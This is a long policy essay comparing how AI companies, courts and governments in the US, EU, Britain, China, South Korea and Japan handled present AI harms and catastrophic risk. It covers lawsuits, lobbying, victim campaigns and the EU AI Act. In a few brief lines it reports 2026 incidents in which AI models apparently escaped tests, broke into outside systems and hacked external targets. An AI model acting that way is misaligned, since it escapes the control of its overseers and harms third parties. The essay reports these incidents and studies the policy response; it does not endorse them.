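A company may adopt a mild rule voluntarily to avoid a harsher law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this for pollution. Consumers can campaign for regulation, but campaigning is costly, so if companies clean up enough on their own, consumers have less to gain from a law and may not bother. The economists also found that companies cut releases of toxic chemicals more where membership in conservation groups had grown. They took this growth as a sign of a greater threat of regulation, but it might also reflect a change in what local customers and workers wanted, so the evidence is only suggestive.

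A simplified version of the idea needs four quantities. *C* is what a new law would cost the company, *p* is the chance of that law if the company does nothing, *q* is the chance if it regulates itself, and *V* is the cost of regulating itself. The company's expected cost is *pC* if it does nothing and *V + qC* if it volunteers. Volunteering is therefore cheaper when

*V < (p − q)C*

Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million, and self-regulation would cost $10 million and lower the chance of the law from 40% to 20%. If the company does nothing, its expected cost is $40 million. If it regulates itself, its expected cost is $30 million, made up of $10 million for self-regulation and an expected $20 million from the law. Self-regulation therefore saves it an expected $10 million, and it would be willing to spend up to $20 million on it.

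This reasoning does not work for a law that already exists. A hiring software company cannot make the Civil Rights Act less likely to exist by publishing a fairness policy. Both *p* and *q* are 1, so the right-hand side is zero and no spending is worthwhile for this reason. The company may still want to make its software fairer, because it will owe less in damages if it injures fewer people. But once someone has sued, it can often save more by contesting the claim.

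The model also helps explain why companies make many of their promises together. If one developer's framework lowers the chance of a law by only five percentage points, the $5 million benefit doesn't justify the framework's $10 million cost. But each developer gains if all the major developers adopt frameworks and the chance falls by 20 points. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes a related prisoner's dilemma in which all the companies benefit if everyone is careful, but each is tempted to cut corners while the others are careful.

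On September 29, 2026, after the summer's break-ins, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as making industry self-regulation Washington's official response to the failures. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so legislation remains a threat.

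The simple model fits California less well, because the legislature passed SB 53 even though companies already had frameworks. The frameworks may have made the law easier to pass, since legislators could point to practices that already worked. Wildeford regards this as the normal path and compares it to aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards later became the basis of federal rules.

A company could still gain in that case if its framework made the eventual law cheaper to follow. Suppose self-regulation leaves the chance of a law at 40% but cuts the law's cost to the company from $100 million to $60 million, because legislators copy what the company already does. The company's expected cost is then $34 million ($10 million for self-regulation plus $24 million for the law), compared with $40 million without self-regulation. This version better fits a law that took most of its publication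 duties from existing company practice.

Promises can also increase a company's legal risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues pointed out that courts can treat a common industry practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If the company's promises in the original example added $12 million in expected damages, the expected cost of volunteering would rise from $30 million to $42 million. The company would then do better to do nothing, which would cost $40 million. Wording the promises vaguely would cost it less than either.

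### What did the companies argue in court?

In January 2025 Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's case on First Amendment grounds. It argued that the claims would violate its users' right to receive the chatbot's speech, whether or not the chatbot had a right to speak. The judge did not accept this argument at that stage.

A Texas mother told the Senate in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to send her case to private arbitration, under terms of service that her son had accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. The company disputed her account.

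OpenAI used a wider range of defenses when it answered the Raine family's lawsuit in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argued that he had misused the product. OpenAI's terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. Under the terms, users also relied on ChatGPT's answers at their own risk.

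OpenAI also cited Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from lawsuits over content that other people provide. The law clearly covers a website that hosts a user's comment, but it fits a chatbot much less well because the chatbot writes the words itself. Sam Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that Section 230 was not the right framework for AI.

These filings don't reliably show what the companies believe. Defendants normally raise every defense they can, partly because they may lose the right to use any they leave out. OpenAI also announced parental controls on the day the Raines sued, so it was willing to change the product while denying that it owed the family anything.

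Still, the misuse defense differs sharply from what companies say about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats potential misuse of a model to build a weapon as a reason for OpenAI to add safeguards, but in the Raine case the company treated misuse as a reason to blame the user. One difference is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has followed its framework, while a jury could decide whether the company is responsible for Adam's death.

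### What did they ask legislators for?

Developers' positions on catastrophic-risk bills are a better test, because these bills address the same harm but impose different kinds of obligation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California bill that would have let the attorney general seek large penalties after a disaster. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Meta objected that the bill would make developers of open models liable for what other people did with those models. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill.

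In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the bill's penalties that applied before any harm had occurred. It wanted companies held responsible for actual catastrophes instead, with courts considering how good a company's safety plan was. The legislature made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

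Companies were more comfortable with SB 53, which required transparency and had much smaller penalties. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote. OpenAI did not, but asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law, which lost safety and liability provisions before it passed.

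Illinois bill SB 3444 separated the two kinds of obligation even more clearly. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, if they published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Most of these companies already wrote such documents. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill, and later that Anthropic opposed it.

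OpenAI had proposed a similar exchange to the White House in March 2025. Developers that worked voluntarily with the federal government would get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. OpenAI came close to openly stating the reasoning in the economists' model, though it also had a fair argument that complying with 50 different laws would be wasteful.

Political spending shows that much of the industry resisted even modest laws on catastrophic risk. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. Brockman contributed his own money, not OpenAI's. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE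 Act. Meta put $20 million into a separate group in California. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safety rules.

The evidence therefore suggests that, for most companies, the difference between catastrophic risks and present harms mattered less than whether they could design the rules themselves or a judge or jury could hold them liable. They opposed or tried to limit liability for catastrophes, and they also wrote voluntary rules about present harms, including acceptable use policies and parental controls. In January 2026 OpenAI joined Common Sense Media in proposing a California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots, with age checks and independent audits. Some child-safety groups objected that it gave injured families too little power to sue.

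Anthropic is a partial exception, because it accepted liability for actual catastrophes and opposed the Illinois shield. This may have been a small concession, since a disaster large enough to trigger such liability could bankrupt the company anyway, and negligence law already applied. Anthropic has faced few lawsuits over injuries to users, so it is hard to know how it would respond to a family like the Raines. The closest comparison may be the copyright lawsuit that authors brought against it, which it contested before agreeing to pay $1.5 billion in 2025.

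### Were they sincere?

Developers probably had motives besides avoiding regulation when they wrote rules on catastrophic risk. Some of their founders had worried about such risks for years. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another careful project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The promise required nothing of OpenAI unless that happened, but it is difficult to explain as a response to legislators, because no serious bill on frontier AI existed at the time.

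Sincere concern could also explain why the frameworks covered pathogens and not biased hiring. People who believe AI could kill millions will spend most of their effort preventing that, and they may also think the courts can deal with discrimination. A company can hold these views and still let its lawyers contest every claim, especially if it has a duty to its investors.

A company might also support regulation to burden its rivals. A developer that already has a safety team can write the required documents cheaply, while a new competitor would have to hire a team. SB 53 is poorly suited to burdening new competitors because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues, but it could still hurt large competitors that spend less on safety.

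Reputation is another reason, because businesses may prefer to buy from a developer that seems careful, and researchers may prefer to work for one. When the law encourages companies to warn about catastrophe, their warnings are weak evidence that they are either sincere or seeking good publicity. According to Basu, for example, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus, but companies that sell shares routinely disclose serious risks to avoid being sued later.

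These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Main motive | If the threat of a law disappears | If a strict law would bind every developer | If outsiders cannot see a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding regulation | Weakens its rules | Opposes the law | Neglects the safeguard |
| Concern about catastrophe | Keeps its rules | Usually supports the law | Keeps the safeguard |
| Burdening rivals | Keeps only rules that cost it little | Supports the law if rivals would pay more | Neglects the safeguard |
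| Reputation | Keeps rules that customers notice | Depends on public opinion | Neglects the safeguard |

The threat of federal regulation fell sharply in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Companies kept their frameworks, and Wildeford noted that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI released new ones around the time of a summit in Paris that February. But they may have been keeping promises from the Seoul summit or worrying about state bills. A year later, Anthropic dropped its apparent promise to pause and blamed its competitors.

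The companies differ more on safeguards that outsiders could not see. Anthropic discarded its three days of flawed training months before the public knew of any break-in. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. One example from each company is weak evidence, and Anthropic chose to publicize its own, which makes it look good.

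Internal records would be better evidence, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI could force the company to hand over emails about why it adopted, changed or ignored parts of its framework. A message recommending a policy because it might stop a bill would support the economists' explanation. Records showing that executives delayed a profitable release because of a danger no outsider could have detected would support the view that they meant what they said.

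## Did organized victims decide which harms got binding safeguards?

Parents who had lost children to suicide sued chatbot companies and testified in the Senate. An AI-enabled pandemic has not happened, so it has no victims who could do the same. If pressure from victims turns a company's promise into a legal duty, that would help explain why present harms and catastrophic risks led to different safeguards.

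### Who organizes, and who pays?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Everyone in a group benefits from a new safeguard whether or not they helped win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose a campaign would cost $100,000 and win a safeguard worth $10 million. If five families would gain $2 million each, any one of them has reason to pay for the whole campaign, but if a million people would gain $10 each, no one has reason to pay for it alone.

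Large groups can get around this by offering benefits only to members. AARP, whose charitable arm backed the older applicants in the Workday case, attracts members partly with discounts and also lobbies for them.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson also considered who bears the cost of a rule. This gave four kinds of politics:

| | A few pay | Many pay |
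|---|---|---|
| **A few benefit** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight | Client politics: a small group wins a favor at public expense |
| **Many benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics: an advocate has to rouse the public | Majoritarian politics: most people expect to gain and to pay, as with Social Security |

Rules against biased hiring software and rules on catastrophic risk both belong under entrepreneurial politics, in which benefits are spread widely and costs are concentrated. The hiring rules benefit a large number of applicants, most of whom will never know they needed protection. Software vendors and employers, which have trade associations, pay for them. Rules on catastrophic risk benefit nearly everyone, including people not yet born, while a handful of developers pay.

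Child safety is harder to classify. Limits on chatbots give millions of families a small benefit each, but the bereaved parents who led the campaign had an enormous personal stake. In practice, the campaign has looked more like interest-group politics.

Wilson thought a law with widely shared benefits could still pass. Ralph Nader had no organized group of future crash victims behind him when he attacked the car industry's safety record in 1965, and Congress passed a car safety law the next year. But such a law needs a skilled advocate, and a scandal usually helps.

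### What did parents, unions and civil rights groups win?

Megan Garcia campaigned for SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, alongside the senator who wrote it. Another victim, Elliston Berry, was central to the federal Take It Down Act. She was 14 when a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. Her family took the case to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the bill.

Specialist law firms made it easier for families to sue. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which a former asbestos lawyer founded in 2021, represents Garcia and helped file seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025. The Raine family's firm, Edelson, had earlier sued Facebook under the Illinois biometric law. Such firms usually take a share of any payout instead of charging the family, so a parent does not have to pay for a long case against a rich company.

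Common Sense Media gave the parents' cause permanent staff and lobbyists, but it did not always win. It sponsored a stricter California bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill on the day he signed SB 243, saying it might completely ban minors from using the chatbots.

American actors already had a union, SAG-AFTRA, when AI began to threaten them. It went on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI. Its new contract required studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica and to pay for using it. The common claim leaves out this kind of safeguard, which is binding but came from collective bargaining. The case fits Olson's theory well because the members already paid dues and could all stop work together.

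Most of the people civil rights groups defended did not belong to an organized group. The civil rights groups had their own lawyers and donors, so they could bring cases like those against Facebook's job ads and Clearview AI without waiting for victims to organize.

### The Meta settlement

The methods that families and states used against AI companies came largely from their cases against social media companies. Lawyers learned to get around Section 230 by challenging a product's design instead of what its users posted. State attorneys general learned to compare a company's public promises about safety with what it knew internally.

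Meta was the main target. After newspapers reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, a bipartisan investigation led to the states' case, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). The trial began on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later.

News reports gave several figures for the deal because they were counting different things:

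| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $11.7 billion | Guaranteed payments over ten years to 47 states, Washington, D.C. and three territories |
| $16.7 billion | The guaranteed payments plus money that depends on what Meta's rivals do |
| $17.1 billion | All of the above plus $459.3 million for an older privacy case about Cambridge Analytica |
| About $18 billion | All of the above plus a separate deal with Texas |
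| $942 million | New Mexico's own case against Meta, which is not part of the settlement |

The first three figures come from Becker's Behavioral Health, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains the addition of Texas. Meta (2026) says about $12.7 billion of the $18 billion is certain. The states get the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. The $18 billion total is therefore misleading if given without this condition.

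Facebook and Instagram now limit under-18s to a combined two hours a day by default and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. The federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, though some outlets described it as awaiting approval.

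More than 3,000 individuals and families and about 1,300 school districts had injury claims against social media companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). James Speta, a law professor quoted in Smalley's *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* (2026), thought the mounting lawsuits, recent courtroom losses and parents' anger had all pushed Meta to settle.

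But the families did not control the states' case. The attorneys general settled before Mark Zuckerberg testified. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Common Sense Media said it would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more about what Meta knew. Families can continue their own suits, but JURIST notes that the agreement gives them no right to sue if Meta breaks it.

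The settlement is mostly about social media features, so it is at best a marginal AI safeguard. The outcome of New Mexico's case came closer to being one. In August a judge there ordered Meta to restrict its AI chatbots for minors and limit minors' time on its platforms, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). The order covers only that state and sets no deadline, and Meta plans to appeal.

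The judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, and California used the same legal theory against OpenAI three months later. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October followed New Mexico's consumer protection case. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they also want courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. If they succeed, a legal method that lawyers developed to protect children on Instagram will have produced a safeguard against loss of control.

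### Who stood in for the victims of a catastrophe?

Three states passed frontier statutes, even though Olson's reasoning implies that catastrophic risk should have attracted almost no lobbying. A small group of researchers, donors and young activists did much of the advocacy that victims do on other issues.

The researchers gave credibility to warnings about catastrophic risk. In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman. The center's political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047.

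Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Olson's theory allows for this, because a member who cares enough and can afford it may pay for something that benefits everyone. But such funding also leaves a cause dependent on a few rich people, as critics of the movement often point out.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, at 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms, which Revanur feared would be racially biased. The group later co-sponsored the catastrophic-risk bills SB 1047 and SB 53. Its history suggests that the same organizers can work on both present harms and catastrophic risks.

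AI companies' own staff came closest to being an interest group with a personal stake. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers. Some had left OpenAI under agreements that meant they could lose their shares if they criticized the company. SB 53's whistleblower protection later gave some employees a right they could enforce themselves.

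These advocates fit Wilson's theory better than Olson's. They also won less than they asked for, as Wilson's theory would predict when a few wealthy companies bear the costs.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years working on AI training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and said their safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, but did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

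Others had resigned with similar warnings before Coxon. Fortune (2026) reported that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Unlike the earlier posts, it came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and after more than 1,000 AI company employees had asked the government that summer to pace development (BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?*).

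Critics say such warnings exaggerate the technology to raise company valuations and attract rules that favor the largest developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That is hard to believe of Coxon, who left two months before any of the company's shares would have vested. It is harder to rule out for people who still work there, though admitting that their employer has no plan seems unlikely to promote the company.

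Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four more working days before the November election. The Speaker did plan a vote on a narrow bill about data centers, which had drawn nationwide protests in July. People who live near a data center know who they are and how it may harm them, so Olson would have expected them to get attention first.

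Three weeks after the resignation, with Senate talks on a binding law stalled, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. A hundred million views did not give the cause members, dues or an office in each legislator's district. The attention may still lead to a law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) concluded that the midterm elections favored candidates who back AI regulation, though the center supports such regulation.

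The Hugging Face break-in also came too late to explain the frontier statutes, because the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois had all passed their bills by then.

### Organization or available law?

Present harms differ from one another in both respects, so they offer a better test than comparing them all with catastrophic risk:

| Harm | Organized victims? | Suitable older law? | Binding result |
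|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that harm children | Yes | Disputed | New laws such as SB 243 |
| Digital copies of actors | Yes | Limited | Union contract |
| Biased hiring software | Few, but civil rights groups helped | Yes | Settlements, state rules and some new laws |
| Cloned voices in phone calls | Very few | Yes | FCC ruling |
| Catastrophic risk | None, but advocates stood in | Very little | Frontier statutes |

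Fraud is the clearest problem for the theory that organized victims decide which harms get binding safeguards. Fraud victims are numerous, often ashamed, and seldom know one another. Yet the FCC acted on cloned voices 18 days after the fake Biden call, because it could use an older law. Applicants rejected by software rarely know it, but they also had an older law to rely on.

Officials could act without a campaign when an older law clearly applied. Otherwise, someone had to organize, whether parents, actors or people worried about a future disaster. Better-organized groups did not consistently get stronger safeguards. Parents campaigned hard for the stricter California bill and lost, while phone customers got a nationwide rule without organizing.

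However, older laws also came from organizing. Civil rights campaigners won the 1964 ban on job discrimination, which still benefits rejected applicants today, many of them too young to remember the movement. The American Civil Liberties Union's Illinois branch pushed for the state's 2008 biometric law.

Organization may matter most for keeping a safeguard once it exists. Colorado dropped a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination before the duty took effect, and the FTC set aside its order against the review-writing service Rytr. In both cases, the people who stood to lose were scattered and mostly didn't know it. Children had more powerful defenders. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, for example, spared state laws protecting minors when they limited state rules about catastrophic risk.

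## Is the split a feature of the United States?

American legislators have mostly dealt with runaway agents and biased hiring tools in separate laws, if at all. The European Union covered both in one law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Britain, China, South Korea and Japan took other approaches, so comparing all these jurisdictions helps show how much of the split comes from the American legal system.

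### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database, as Clearview AI did. It classes other uses, like screening job applicants, as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias and let people oversee the systems.

The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that about 15 models fell between the European and Californian thresholds in May 2026, and three were above both.

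The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, jointly adopted all these rules, but some do not apply yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply to stand-alone systems, including hiring software, from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. The rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. The delay does not directly affect enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

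The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore already fine a frontier developer for neglecting systemic risks, but the high-risk rules for hiring software will not apply for another year. Until then, rejected applicants in Europe have to rely on older discrimination and privacy laws, much like applicants in the United States.

The omnibus did strengthen some protections against present harms. From December 2, 2026, it bans certain AI systems that produce intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the omnibus also gives companies more legal room to process personal data when they check for bias.

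### What the Code of Practice took from company frameworks

The Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models only in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, fills in the details. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders including model developers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs for its safety and security chapter.

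The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

A signatory must write a framework that sets out its risk levels and the safeguards for each. If it judges a model's risks unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before release. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to or safer than one it has already assessed.

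The chapter mentions discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material only as examples to consider when looking for further systemic risks. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and could have a significant effect across the European market. A biased hiring tool or a scam against one pensioner would rarely qualify.

Most of this procedure would have been familiar to the companies. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) compares the required framework to existing company safety policies, and the report on each model to the model cards that companies already published. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's measures with what companies were already doing. CSIS says Oxford research of this kind found a great deal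 of alignment.

Companies probably influenced the Code considerably, because they had published their first frameworks in 2023, before work on it began. But the similarity between the Code and those frameworks doesn't by itself prove that the drafters copied the companies. CSIS argues that American and European rules developed together because many of the same people worked on both. Bengio, for example, had supported California's SB 1047.

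The Code also required more than companies were already doing. According to AI Frontiers, when the Code appeared, Anthropic's policy did not cover manipulation and Meta's did not cover loss of control. Signatories must estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm, whereas companies had mostly tested only what a model could do. But each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. The EU made frontier safety a legal duty but left developers to write its most important details, as California did.

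Regulators will presume that a signatory that follows the Code is complying with the Act, which CSET calls a strong incentive to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

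### Will the Commission use its new powers?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the model duties through its AI Office. The Commission says it can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and order a company to restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also enforce the bans on certain uses, so one body now has some power over both kinds of harm. National authorities will supervise most high-risk uses.

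The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After the summer's break-ins, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

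The European Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them in December or January, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good defense. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. The Act exempts research, and AI Frontiers had warned a year earlier that models for purely internal use fell outside the Code. But the Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could count as a failure to do so. That argument seems stronger for a model the company later sold in Europe than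 for one it never released.

The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff in July, 38 of them on its AI safety team. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 for that team. Penalties could also have political consequences. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned the EU of "a very big price".

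### Britain

Britain comes closest to the American pattern, since its AI Security Institute tests frontier models only by agreement. During the 2024 Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the voluntary agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

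Established regulators have much stronger powers over present harms. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In November 2025 it fined one operator £50,000 for lacking proper age checks on its "nudify" site, which uses AI to make fake nude pictures. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over Grok's sexualized images. However, lawmakers wrote the Act mainly for search engines and sites where users share content, so it did not cover every chatbot, as Ofcom acknowledged.

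The data protection authority has also changed a product without a lawsuit. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice against Snap for failing to assess the risks that its My AI chatbot posed to children's privacy. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the authority closed the case in May 2024.

### China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has more power over AI products than any American agency. It and six other agencies issued rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Providers must prevent discrimination, protect personal data and keep minors from becoming dependent on their services. If a chatbot could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithms with the government. Officials use these checks largely to control political content, so the checks protect the government as well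 as users.

More specific rules followed. Since January 2024, a regulation on minors has required online services to limit children's use and spending. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. Rules on humanlike companions took effect in July 2026. A December 2025 draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide.

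China has mostly left frontier risk to voluntary measures. A national standards committee published version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It discusses loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, but does not bind companies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' policies with the EU Code, lists detailed frameworks from five American developers but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

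An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks. It states policy but sets no thresholds or tests for developers. The 2023 rules exempt research that does not lead to a public service, so they would not apply to an agent that escaped from an internal test.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, covers both kinds of harm, as the EU's law does. Companies must manage risks and provide human oversight when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending, and must label AI-generated content. Further duties apply to developers of models that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, are among the most advanced, and pose a serious risk to people's lives or rights. These developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, prepare for safety incidents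 and report the results to the science ministry. When the law took effect, officials said no model yet met all three conditions.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. In 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103 million won under an older privacy law, partly for training its chatbot Lee Luda on people's private messages without proper consent.

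Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI requires even less. It calls on companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate abuses and give advice, but it sets no penalties for either kind of harm. For present harms, Japan relies on older laws and official requests. Its privacy regulator warned OpenAI in 2023 not to collect sensitive data without permission, and in January 2026 the government asked X to stop Grok from making sexualized images of real people. Japan also has an AI safety institute, which publishes guidance but cannot block a model.

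### Which explanations fit other countries?

| Place | Binding rules on present harms | Binding rules on catastrophic risk | One AI law for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Older laws and some new state laws | A few state laws | No |
| European Union | Older laws and bans on some uses; high-risk rules from December 2027 | Duties for systemic-risk models, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes |
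| Britain | Online safety, privacy and discrimination laws | None aimed at frontier developers | No |
| China | Rules on chatbots, labels, minors and companions | Very little aimed at frontier developers | No |
| South Korea | Older laws and duties for important decisions | Duties above 10^26 calculations, with small fines | Yes |
| Japan | Older laws | None aimed at frontier developers | Yes, but without penalties |

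Existing legal powers explain the British and Japanese cases fairly well, but not the Chinese one. China's Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market but has used that power mainly to control content. Chinese officials could have demanded tests of whether chatbots could help people make biological weapons, but apparently had other priorities. Legislatures can also create powers that regulators lack, as the EU and South Korea did.

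Developers' expertise matters in every country. Even the EU and South Korea rely on companies to test their own models and report the results. But Britain's institute has plenty of expertise and still cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

The companies' interests look similar in Europe and the United States. Most leading American developers signed a Code that let them set their own risk levels. According to CSIS, the industry objected to mandatory outside evaluation, which would have given outsiders more influence over the result. Chinese developers' motives are harder to judge because the government can pressure them in private.

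Organized victims had some influence in Britain and South Korea. Ian Russell, whose 14-year-old daughter Molly died in 2017 after seeing material about self-harm online, campaigned for Britain's Online Safety Act. After women in South Korea protested against deepfake pornography in 2024, legislators made it a crime to possess or watch it. China adopted strict rules for minors without an independent movement of this kind, so such rules do not always require organized victims.

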